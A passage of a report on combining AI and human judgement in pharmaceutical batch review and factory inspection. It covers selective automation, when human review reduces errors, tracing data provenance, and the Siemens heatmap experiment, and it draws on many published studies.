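| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Both forms of selective automation beat the AI alone, so people contributed something. But showing them the AI's probability on the cases they still decided added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This makes sense because the AI is unsure about those cases, and a probability of 55%, for example, barely favours one answer over the other.

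Selective automation also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds, when they decided everything with the AI's help, to 20 seconds with the AI's probability displayed and 16 seconds without it. The 20- and 16-second averages include the statements the AI decided.

Where the law requires a person to decide, as it does for certifying a batch in the EU, only the options in the first three rows of the table are available. Showing people the AI's probability added 3.4 points, and showing it as one of three coarse levels worked as well as giving the exact number.

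Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. Of the statements that participants declared certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. In an earlier study, also led by Agarwal, professional radiologists instead judged their own accuracy reasonably well but discounted the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it.

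If quality experts resemble the radiologists, evidence of the AI's past accuracy should help them more than evidence of their own mistakes. A company would have to measure both how much its experts underrate the AI and how much they overrate themselves, because either could make them accept too little advice, and their decisions alone wouldn't reveal the cause.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to a given probability as they had before. With web access, Sol alone got 86.4% of the statements right. The best split would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would improve on Sol alone by less than half a percentage point. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, they would get 83.0% right, which is lower than Sol's accuracy alone.

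Even these figures may overstate people's performance relative to Sol's. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. However, the estimate doesn't account for the possibility that participants might learn to defer more if they knew they were working with a much better model.

### Counting the same evidence twice

GPT-4o's assessments were fairly independent of the fact-checkers' assessments. The correlation between them was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. An inspector and a camera checking the same solder joint rely on much more of the same information. Their agreement may mean little, because the same shadow could cause an error in both assessments.

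People often treat two sources as independent when they rely partly on the same evidence, a tendency called correlation neglect. For example, suppose a reviewer thinks a batch is equally likely to be damaged or sound, then sees a temperature trace that is four times as likely for a damaged batch as for a sound one. The odds of damage are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

An AI that has read only the same trace also reports an 80% chance of damage. The chance is still 80%, because the AI has added no evidence. A reviewer who treats its report as independent multiplies the 4 to 1 odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If company policy is to destroy any batch with more than a 90% chance of damage, the reviewer would destroy this one only because of the double counting. If the AI had instead based its 80% on an independent chemical test, 94% would be correct.

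*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to a person's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the advice badly with what the person already knows. Advice does harm when the penalty exceeds the added value. How much the AI adds depends on the overlap, which is the share of its information that is redundant for that person.

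With little overlap, even a weak AI's advice helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so it is better to withhold it until the AI is good enough to outweigh the double counting. With high overlap, advice is never the best option, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. At every level of overlap, automation eventually becomes the best choice if the AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

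These results concern a model of a reviewer, and Amin and colleagues did not test them on inspectors. Double counting also can't explain the fact-checking results, where people gave the AI too little weight. But the model shows why a company shouldn't choose an adviser on accuracy alone. A camera that detects 95% of the defects an inspector can already see may be less useful than an X-ray system that detects 80% of a kind of defect the inspector can't see. The fact-checking results also may not carry over to inspection because, as Amin and colleagues point out, the method behind that experiment relies on an assumption that usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence.

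### Reasons to involve an expert anyway

The case for automation so far comes mostly from tasks unlike quality work. Participants in the fact-checking experiment were members of the public who did a session of about 44 minutes, with no professional training in the task and no responsibility for the result. A process engineer with fifteen years on one production line could well be better than the AI, and in the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did well when the people were better. Experiments with real inspectors, such as one at a Siemens electronics factory, are better evidence for inspection. Expertise alone isn't enough, though, since the radiologists also used the AI badly.

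Selective automation based only on the AI's confidence can also waste an expert's knowledge of things the data doesn't show. For example, an engineer may know that a supplier changed a resin last week, so sound parts now look slightly different. If the AI is just as confident as before, the engineer never sees the affected parts. A company can reduce this risk by also using other criteria to send cases to people, for example by sending them any lot made after a change of material, equipment or site.

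Another argument for review is that people may prevent rare mistakes with severe consequences. Afroogh and colleagues argue that this may make it worthwhile to keep people involved in high-risk tasks even when the AI is more accurate on average. They would automate simple, low-risk tasks, keep strict human oversight of simple, high-risk tasks, and have people lead complex, high-risk tasks while the AI criticises their reasoning.

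This proposal is a sensible starting point, but Afroogh and colleagues haven't tested it, and it assumes that people will notice the rare mistakes. They also mention evidence that faulty AI can mislead even specialist clinicians. Another study they describe, on patient care, concluded that AI was best used as a first screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. For some patients in between, where uncertainty was greatest, using no AI gave better results.

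Finally, full automation may cost too much. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that raising a model from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than making it good. A firm may therefore do better to accept a less accurate model and pay people to handle what remains. Using data on 420 tasks that involve computer vision, they estimate that a typical firm could economically automate work that accounts for about 11% of the labour cost of these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply if many firms use the same AI service, because they split the development cost. However, the estimate covers only costs, and a cheaper division of labour still has to produce acceptable decisions.

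### A comparison with invented numbers

In this invented example, an AI judges 10,000 cases. It is confident about 8,000 and gets 1% of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 2,000 and gets 20% of those wrong. People working without the AI get 4% of the first group wrong and 10% of the second.

When people review the AI's outputs instead, they catch 50% of its errors on the confident cases and 60% on the unsure ones. They also wrongly overturn 1% of its correct outputs on the confident cases and 5% on the unsure ones.

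| Arrangement | Errors, confident cases | Errors, unsure cases | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI decides everything | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| People decide everything alone | 320 | 200 | 520 |
| Selective automation | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| People review every AI output | 119 | 240 | 359 |

Selective automation makes the fewest errors here and needs only 2,000 human decisions instead of 10,000. Reviewing everything produces fewer errors overall than full automation, but it adds errors in the cases where the AI is confident. Reviewers catch 40 of the AI's 80 errors in those cases, but they also wrongly change 1% of its 7,920 correct outputs, which creates 79 new errors and brings the total to 119.

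On the unsure cases, experts who review the AI's output make 240 errors, compared with 400 for the AI alone. Experts who don't see the AI's output make even fewer, perhaps because its wrong suggestions mislead reviewers. A company should therefore also measure how its experts perform without help. If it compared reviewers only with the AI, it would wrongly conclude that experts should see the AI's output in these cases.

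### When review reduces errors

The example leads to a general rule. For any group of cases, let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. If nobody reviews the outputs, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *w*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Review reduces the total only if

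*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

Review helps only when the catch rate times the AI's error rate exceeds the wrong-overturn rate times the AI's correct rate. For the unsure cases, these products are 12% and 4%, so review helps. For the confident cases, they are 0.5% and 0.99%, so review does harm.

If reviewers caught 50% of the errors in the confident cases, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about one correct output in 200 to reduce errors overall. If the AI improved until it was wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the limit would be about one in 2,000. A reviewer who reduced errors with last year's model can therefore add errors with this year's, even if the reviewer's own performance is the same.

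Now suppose the company requires a second measurement before anyone can overrule the AI, and wrong overturns fall to 0.2% on confident cases and 1% on unsure ones. If reviewers still catch as many errors as before, reviewing everything results in 232 errors, 56 on confident cases and 176 on unsure ones, which is fewer than with selective automation. Better catch rates would also help, but less on the confident cases, where even perfect detection could remove only 80 errors.

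The calculation changes again if some errors are worse than others. Suppose all 8,000 confident outputs are verdicts that an item is good. The AI's 80 errors are then defective items that it passes. Reviewers catch 40 of these but wrongly reject 79 good items. This lowers the total cost of errors if a missed defect costs more than about twice as much as a false reject. If it costs ten times as much, the total falls from 800 to 479 times the cost of a false reject.

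That saving is 321 units over 8,000 cases, or about 0.04 per case, before counting the reviewers' time. If reviewing an item costs more than about 4% of the cost of scrapping a good one, review costs more than it saves, even here.

For items that the AI rejects, the consequences are reversed, because a reviewer who overturns a correct rejection releases a defective item. If all 8,000 outputs were rejections, with the same rates, review would save 40 good items and release 79 defective ones. A company might therefore let reviewers reject items that the AI has passed, but require a retest before they pass anything it has rejected. It should measure the AI's error rate separately for passes and rejections, since many rejections may be wrong where defects are rare.

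Catch rates are hard to estimate from ordinary work because it contains few errors. If the AI is wrong on 1% of confident cases, 500 of them will contain about five errors. A reviewer who catches three of those five could have a true catch rate of 30% or 85%. The errors that matter most may be even rarer. A reviewer who reliably spots misprinted labels could have a high overall catch rate and still miss hairline cracks, so a single average can make review look more protective than it is.

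### Setting the threshold

The split into 8,000 confident and 2,000 unsure cases depends on the confidence threshold, which the company chooses. To set it, the company can group cases with known answers by the AI's confidence score, then measure the error rates of the AI and the reviewers in each group. If all errors matter equally, the AI should decide cases in the groups where it makes fewer errors than the reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues found their limits of 33% and 69% this way. If missed defects cost more than false rejections, the company should compare costs instead of error counts, and will probably require more confidence for the AI to pass an item than to reject one.

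The scores don't have to be calibrated from the start. In the experiment, the researchers divided GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bands and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its band. A factory can do the same with past inspections if it has enough confirmed results, including some for items it passed.

Changing the threshold also changes the defect rate among the items reviewers see. If 5% of all items are defective but 30% of the doubtful ones are, a reviewer who still expects 5% will be too ready to pass them. In the experiment's version of selective automation without AI assistance, participants learned that 57% of the statements they would see were true, compared with 65% overall. A company should tell its reviewers the defect rate among the items they will see and update it whenever the threshold changes.

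Someone also has to keep checking the cases that the AI decides alone, since a change in materials or equipment can make its confidence scores wrong. A random 1% sample of the 8,000 confident cases would have 80 cases, with about one error at the expected error rate of 1%. If the rate rose to 10%, the sample would contain about eight errors, and the problem would be obvious. A rise to 2% would double the number of errors but be very hard to detect with 80 cases, so a company that needs to detect it has to check many more.

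## Checking the data behind an output and showing it to the user

An AI advising on an overheated batch uses the temperature trace, the batch record and the stability data, and the reviewer usually checks its advice against the same files. If the logger's clock was wrong or someone typed the wrong lot number, the AI and the reviewer can reach the same wrong conclusion. The company and the reviewer therefore both need to know how reliable the records are.

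Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Is the source reliable? A temperature logger is, for instance, if its readings match a calibrated thermometer.
- Does the user believe that the source is reliable?
- Does the user act on the output?

*LLM or Human?* (2026) distinguishes between trustworthiness, trust and reliance, which can occur in any combination. A Qualified Person may distrust a logger that works perfectly, or doubt an AI's summary and still sign because the truck is waiting. Each therefore needs its own measurement. Testing the source measures trustworthiness, asking the user measures trust, and counting what the user accepts measures reliance.

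*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of people using AI advice and finds that nearly all measured reliance, while few measured whether people became sceptical or checked anything. It also separates trying to check from succeeding, since someone can open the right document and still overlook the error.

A display should help people believe and act on an AI's outputs according to how reliable they are. A display that increases trust in an AI is an improvement only if the AI deserves that trust. One way to test a display is to compare the share of right outputs that people accept with the share of wrong outputs they accept. The gap is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything.

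### Tracing a value to its original record

Suppose an AI's summary of the temperature excursion includes the sentence "The product spent 49 hours above 8 °C." To check it, someone has to find the logger's file, confirm from the serial number that this logger travelled with these pallets, and recalculate the 49 hours. They also need to know whether the logger's calibration was valid and whether anyone changed the file after the journey. A value's provenance is this history of where it came from, who produced it and how it changed.

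Medicines regulators and manufacturers judge records against a list of data-integrity criteria called ALCOA+. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. For the temperature record, they would mean roughly this:

| Criterion | What it requires of the temperature record |
|---|---|
| Attributable | The file identifies the logger, and the system shows who downloaded it |
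| Legible | A reviewer can read the values, units and time zone |
| Contemporaneous | The logger stored each reading when it took it |
| Original | The company has the logger's own file or a verified copy |
| Accurate | The logger's calibration was valid and the calculations are right |
| Complete | The file covers the whole journey, including gaps and alarms |
| Consistent | The times run in order and agree with the delivery papers |
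| Enduring | The file will last for as long as the company has to keep it |
| Available | The Qualified Person can open it before deciding |

Ordinary software can do much of this checking, such as matching serial numbers and comparing times. To see how a value was changed, the reviewer needs the audit trail, where the system logs the old and new values for every change, who made it and when.

An AI summary can easily be incomplete. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample, gets a failing result, declares the test invalid and passes the sample on a retest. This may be legitimate, but the reviewer should know about it. An AI that receives only the final results can't mention the first test.

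The number also has to be traced to the right row, as well as the right document. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, concludes that finding a value in a source is a poor guide to whether the value really came from there. A stability report, for example, may contain the figure 98.2% a dozen times, for different strengths, months and storage temperatures.

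Calculations can go wrong in the same way. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test error in which the share of a website's traffic that came from email is presented as the figure for visitors aged 45 to 70. The number is correct for visitors of all ages, but the calculation left out the age filter. The equivalent in a batch review would be a degradation rate averaged over all strengths of a medicine and presented as the rate for one of them.

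Treating every untraced number as false is also a mistake. *Beyond fabrication* found that most of the numbers a cautious checker could not verify did have a traceable origin. A display should therefore distinguish "not traced yet" from "contradicted by the record", so that the user knows whether to search further or make a correction.

A record can meet all nine ALCOA+ criteria for record quality and still have no bearing on the question. A participant in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) said of one AI reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Reading the AI's text carefully won't reliably reveal weak sources either. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), web search answers based on sources flagged as untrustworthy were as fluent, relevant and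 well scoped as the others. Only the reviewers' overall judgement of whether an answer was fit to publish reflected the weak sources, and only in part.

### Verifying labels

The data behind an inspection model's output includes labels. A label is the recorded answer for an example, such as "cracked" for an X-ray image of a solder joint. The model learns from some labelled examples, and the company tests it on others.

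If the test labels are wrong, the company may choose the wrong model. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in a test set are defective, but the inspectors who labelled them marked five of the defective items as good. A model that finds all 50 defects will appear to make five false rejects, while a model that makes the same five mistakes as the inspectors and no others will get a perfect score. The problem grows as models improve, because label errors make up more of the apparent mistakes. Label errors accounted for most of the GPT-5.6 Sol errors that Agarwal and colleagues checked by hand.

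A second inspector should verify the labels by labelling the items without seeing the first label or the model's output. A physical test, such as cutting through the solder joint and looking at it under a microscope, can settle disagreements. The company should also test a random sample of items on which the inspectors agreed, since both may miss the same crack in a blurred image.

A gallery of correctly labelled images from a supplier of inspection software is very weak evidence of label quality if the supplier chose the images. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, a company needs to check about 300 labels drawn at random and find no errors.

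### How a supplier's certificate gets into a summary

In its letter to Purolea, the firm that let AI agents write its procedures, the FDA also found that the firm relied on suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing at appropriate intervals that the suppliers' testing was reliable. A certificate of analysis reports a supplier's own test results for a lot of material. US rules let a manufacturer use these results in place of most of its own tests only if it establishes the reliability of the supplier's testing at such intervals and runs at least one identity test itself.

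Purolea had also not adequately tested the identity of ingredients at high risk of contamination. The contaminant's name is redacted in the published letter, but the agency noted that ingredients containing it have caused fatal poisonings around the world. The agency did not allege in the letter that any certificate was false or that an AI had read one.

An AI could make the same weakness harder to see. Suppose a syrup maker buys glycerin through a distributor. The distributor retypes the glycerin manufacturer's certificate, including the statement that the lot complies with the limit for diethylene glycol, a toxic solvent that has contaminated glycerin before and killed patients. The syrup maker's AI extracts "complies" from this certificate and similar results from 13 others, then writes, "All 14 incoming materials met their specifications."

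The certificates show only that suppliers reported passing results, but the AI's summary presents this as a fact about the materials. A program that compares the summary with its sources would find no error, because the AI has invented nothing, the sentence matches the certificates, and the link to each one works. A better sentence would be: "Suppliers reported passing results for all 14 materials, and our laboratory has confirmed nine." The reviewer would then know to ask about the other five.

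To test a supplier's claims, the manufacturer can have its own or an independent laboratory analyse the same lots without seeing the certificates, then compare the results with the certified values. It should also confirm with the original manufacturer that a distributor's copy of a certificate matches the original. Results that are identical to the second decimal place in lot after lot are suspicious, because real measurements vary.

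Comparison tests can build reasonable confidence in a supplier's laboratory, but matching results from a few lots are weak evidence about rare failures. If test results for three randomly chosen lots all match their certificates, the certificates could still be wrong for as many as 63% of lots, at 95% confidence. After 20 matches, that upper limit is still 14%. The manufacturer therefore needs to test every lot for a contaminant that could kill someone.

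### What references and labels do to belief

Once a company has worked out how reliable its data is, it has to tell the reviewer. Several experiments have tested how people respond to information about the data behind an AI.

In 2022, before chatbots were common, Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a website that supposedly used AI to read emotions from faces but actually used none (*Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, 2023). About half of the participants saw a sample of training images with correct labels. The rest saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with some happy faces marked as sad. Participants who saw the correct labels rated the training data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale, and people who found the data more credible also trusted the AI more.

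So far, people's beliefs matched the quality of the evidence. But some participants then saw the system classify two white faces correctly and two Black faces incorrectly. In this group, people who considered the data credible rated the AI only slightly more competent than people who didn't (about 3.7 against 3.5). Among participants who saw no results, the ratings were 5.6 and 3.4. Even after seeing the AI fail on half of its examples, people who found the data credible were more willing to follow its advice than those who didn't. Chen and Sundar measured this willingness with a questionnaire, so it may not match what people would do. If it does, training data that seems credible could lead people to keep following a system they have just seen fail.

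References have a similar but smaller effect. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment with 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US population. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and inflation, with or without clickable references, and rated each answer for accuracy, bias and related qualities. References raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The evidence for this small increase is weaker than the paper's main analysis suggests. That analysis gives a p-value below 0.001, but a check that reshuffled people between groups gives 0.03.

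In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral could replace one good reference with a bad one, either a broken link or a page on something else. Each participant in the references group saw three bad references. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer but showed no sign of noticing the bad links. However, only one reference per answer was bad and the text of the answer stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch a false statement.

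In a smaller experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no, one or five citations, which were either relevant search results or links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations did not increase trust more than one.

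Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.6 against 7.7). This suggests that a bad citation raises trust only when people don't check it. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to check citations, and those who did may already have been suspicious.

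Evidence may also reassure people who can't read it. In the first of two experiments by Law and colleagues, 90 people judged ten correct statements about data from a shopping website. One group saw the steps of each calculation in plain form, another saw the program code, and a third saw only the statements. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated the statements' accuracy at 2.55 with the plain steps, 2.44 with the code and 0.93 with the statements alone. Yet the code group did not report understanding the AI's work significantly better than the group that saw only the statements. More than half of the code group were beginners at programming or had never done any.

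These ratings were justified, because every statement was true. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong, and people who saw the readable steps rated those four as less accurate than either of the other groups did. But the display also showed the incorrect values in red. The result shows that people respond when a checking program finds an error, but not whether they would find an unmarked one themselves.

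### From belief to action

Changing what people believe doesn't necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each one to evidence in the source papers, and shows which claims have no support and what the answer left out. In a test, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on missions to Mars, using PaperTrail for one and an ordinary interface with links to source passages for the other.

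Researchers trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with an interface that had ordinary links (3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they changed about the same amount of text with each. On a scale where 1 means leaving the draft unchanged, they scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the researchers were short of time and that learning a new interface took attention away from editing.

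The experiment's sample was small, and another 12 people finished the study but had unusable data, in some cases because the system was slow. The amount of editing is also a crude measure, since one corrected number may matter more than a rewritten paragraph. Still, its results are a reason not to judge a display by whether users say it made them more careful.

An AI also did the matching. PaperTrail's extraction step found 88% of the claims that people had marked in a set of texts. A company that uses such a tool should tell reviewers that if a claim has no warning, the tool may have missed it.

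People may check more if checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people recruited online decided whether to use an AI's verdict on eight claims or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two evidence documents were a click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Only three people never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people clicked 10 to 28% of the time. Those studies used different tasks, so the position of the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

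Participants accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Those who trusted the AI more accepted its verdicts more often and reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). This correlation is fairly weak, and the effect could run either way, since reading the evidence may also lower trust. If trust does reduce checking, reviewers who have seen many good outputs may be the least likely to open the record behind a bad one.

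Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess the sources, and some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. Batch reviewers might likewise give more credit to a supplier's certificate because it reports results to many decimal places.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison for designing a display. They gave 162 members of the US public tables of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group checked the entries against the full article, a second against the three passages that a search program ranked most relevant, and a third against another AI's explanation of why the entry was right.

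The groups had similar overall accuracy (86%, 83% and 81%), and the differences could be due to chance, but they made different kinds of mistakes. The percentages in this table are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.

| What people checked against | Seconds per entry | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
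| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% |

The gap between the last two columns is about 65 percentage points with the full article or the passages, and 39 with the explanation. The explanation came from a second AI and in effect endorsed the work of the AI that had filled in the table. People who saw it had more trust in that first AI, although they trusted the explanation no more than the others trusted the article or the passages.

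The passages saved time without letting more errors through, but people rejected more correct entries, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. For entries that were lists or summaries, people did best with the full article, although its advantage over the passages could be due to chance. A display should therefore show the passage first and let the reviewer open the full document at that passage.

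One objection is that real systems are wrong much less than 30% of the time. Suppose 50 entries in 1,000 were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment. The explanation group would make the fewest mistakes, about 48, because it rejected so few correct entries. The full-article group would make 100 and the passages group 160. But about 30 of the explanation group's mistakes would be wrong entries it accepted, compared with 10 for the passages group. Wrongly rejecting an entry usually means someone has to check the record again, while wrongly accepting one may put a false value in the batch file. Showing passages is probably still better where a false value could harm a patient, though a company with many entries where errors would be harmless might reasonably prefer fewer interruptions.

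A small model generated the explanations in this experiment. It was prompted to justify the entry, although it sometimes identified the entry as wrong. Irons and colleagues suggest that an explanation giving the case for and against might do less harm. Blanchard and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the general pattern: a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

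### How far this applies to quality experts

None of these experiments involved quality professionals or batch records. Most participants were members of the public who had no stake in the answer. The NASA researchers are the closest to the experts this report is about.

A reference alone should raise experts' trust less than other people's. Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry. Quality staff also know their records and are accountable for their decisions, and a procedure can require them to open a document. The rate of under 10% in Ding and colleagues' experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often a Qualified Person would look at the source.

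Expertise protects better against some errors than others. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, researchers judged AI outputs by comparing them with their own past work. A chemist who does this will notice a purity of 112%, but can catch a plausible 99.1% copied from the wrong lot only by checking the record.

Familiarity with AI may not help much either. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reported high AI expertise and frequent use, but labels naming a person or an AI as the writer still biased their judgements of online comments. The PaperTrail result also suggests that experts under time pressure can become more doubtful without acting on their doubts.

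The advantage of passages over explanations probably carries over to quality operations, since an explanation that supports an answer without showing the record gives an expert little to check. The sizes of the effects will probably differ, so a company would have to measure how often its own reviewers accept right and wrong outputs with each display.

### A display for one claim in a batch review

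The syrup maker's AI has now written, in its summary of a batch, that the glycerin met its limit for diethylene glycol. This is an invented display for that claim:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Claim | Glycerin lot G-2207 met the limit for diethylene glycol |
| Source passage | Diethylene glycol, limit 0.10%: complies (certificate of analysis, lot G-2207, page 1) |
| Status of the record | Supplier's result, on a distributor's copy; no confirmed test by our laboratory |
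| Age | Certificate issued 14 months ago; last comparison of this supplier's results with an independent test was 31 months ago, and our procedure requires one every 12 months |
| Conflicting record | Our laboratory measured 0.14% in this lot; the analyst marked the test invalid, with no reason or repeat test on file |

The source passage lets the reviewer check the lot number, the limit and the wording in a few seconds. It also shows that the certificate gives no measured value to compare with the laboratory's 0.14%. But the passage can reveal only errors made between the certificate and the summary. A reviewer who saw just the first two rows would find that they match and move on.

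The status row helps because it shows who did the test. A green "verified" badge would mostly reassure the reviewer without showing what was checked, since it could mean that a chemist repeated the analysis or that a program found the word "complies" in the file. The software should take the status from the laboratory's and the quality unit's systems, because if the AI writes it, the reviewer is checking one AI output against another.

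A record's age is useful to the reviewer only when it is shown with the relevant limit. A comparison test that is 19 months overdue is a reason to doubt the certificate, but "14 months" alone is little help. For other records, the limit might be a calibration date or the approval of a newer version of a procedure.

The conflicting record will probably affect the decision most and is the hardest part of the display to build. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the search program looked for passages that resembled the AI's answer. Such a search tends to find text worded like the answer, and could easily miss a laboratory entry that contains only a lot number and "0.14". The search should use lot number, test and date, and include invalid and superseded results. If it finds nothing, the display should list the systems searched, because an empty box may only mean that nobody connected the laboratory's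 database.

Some common additions would help very little. Four more links to copies of the same certificate would add no evidence, and neither would an AI-written paragraph on why the glycerin is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues report weak and mixed effects from general notices that AI can make mistakes, but more promising results from descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail. Here, such a description could state that this AI often reports a supplier's result as if the company had confirmed it.

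Showing all five parts for every claim would bring back the clutter that made PaperTrail hard to use. People needed 33 seconds to check each entry when they were shown passages. At that rate, a summary with 60 claims would take 33 minutes to check, and a batch review could take longer because its documents are longer than a news article. The company could show all five parts only for claims that could change the release decision or that have a conflicting record or an overdue check, and keep them one click away for the rest.

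## Presenting scores and explanations to factory inspectors

An inspector can often check an AI's claim by looking at the product, whereas a batch reviewer has to find the record behind it. This makes inspection well suited to explanations of an AI's outputs. In an experiment at a Siemens factory, workers were much more accurate when they could see a coloured map of suspected defects. But in other experiments, similar displays led people to overlook faults.

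### One inspection station

Workers at Siemens in Zug, Switzerland, inspect images of circuit boards for missing, wrong and faulty components. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, reproduced this job for an experiment. In its fullest version, the screen showed:

- a photograph of the board;
- a reference image of a faultless board;
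- a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless);
- a heatmap, which is the photograph with colours laid over it to mark where the AI suspects a defect.

The worker then clicked "approve" or "reject".

The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Suppose a board scores 84 and one capacitor is red on the heatmap. The worker compares the capacitor in the photograph with the same spot in the reference image, then rejects the board if the capacitor is the wrong way round or approves it if the red patch is only a reflection. With the score alone, the worker would know that something might be wrong but would have to search the whole board for it.

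The score is also easy to misread, because 84 out of 100 is a warning here but a good mark in most settings. The score isn't a probability, so 84 doesn't mean that 84% of such boards are sound.

### Where the heatmap comes from

Senoner and colleagues explain in their supplement that the AI in this experiment had 200 images of good boards, 50 for each of four products, and no examples of defects. The AI compares each new photograph with these images using structural similarity, a standard measure of how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and local pattern. The quality score is this similarity on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the method looks for any difference from a good board, it can flag new kinds of defects.

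The anomaly heatmap colours each pixel by how much it differs from the good boards, with blue for small differences and yellow or red for large ones.

The heatmap can therefore show a worker where a board looks unusual, but not what is wrong or whether it matters. Dust or a reflection can make a sound joint appear red. A cracked component can stay blue if good ones vary just as much, and a chip with an internal fault may look perfect. But the heatmap can also reveal defects that barely affect the score. Because the score sums up the whole board, a tiny defect might leave it above 90 and still produce a small red spot.

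In many inspection systems, a classifier gives the verdict and a separate method, such as Grad-CAM, produces a heatmap that estimates which parts of the image contributed most to it. That estimate can be wrong. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested such heatmaps on maps of good and bad chips on semiconductor wafers. They blanked out the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measured how quickly the model lost confidence in its verdict. One combination of model and heatmap method scored 0.21 and three others scored between 0.43 and 0.53, where lower is better. When they blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, the ranking reversed.

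A red patch in a plausible place is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on that part of the image. A company that uses this kind of heatmap should run a similar test on its own model, removing pixels in more than one way.

### The Siemens experiment

Senoner and colleagues ran the experiment in the summer of 2021 with 48 workers, who had 13.8 years of experience on average. They randomly gave 22 workers the score alone and 26 the same score with a heatmap. Each worker judged 200 boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes, for a total of 9,600 assessments. All the workers had the reference image, but none knew how accurate the AI was.

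| | Workers with score alone | Workers with score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defect detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and defect detection by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4), without slowing anyone down. Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

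The analysis leaves out eight other workers. Six of them ran out of time, and five of those six had no heatmap. Excluding them could have biased the comparison, but with all 56 workers included, the gain in balanced accuracy is 8.1 points.

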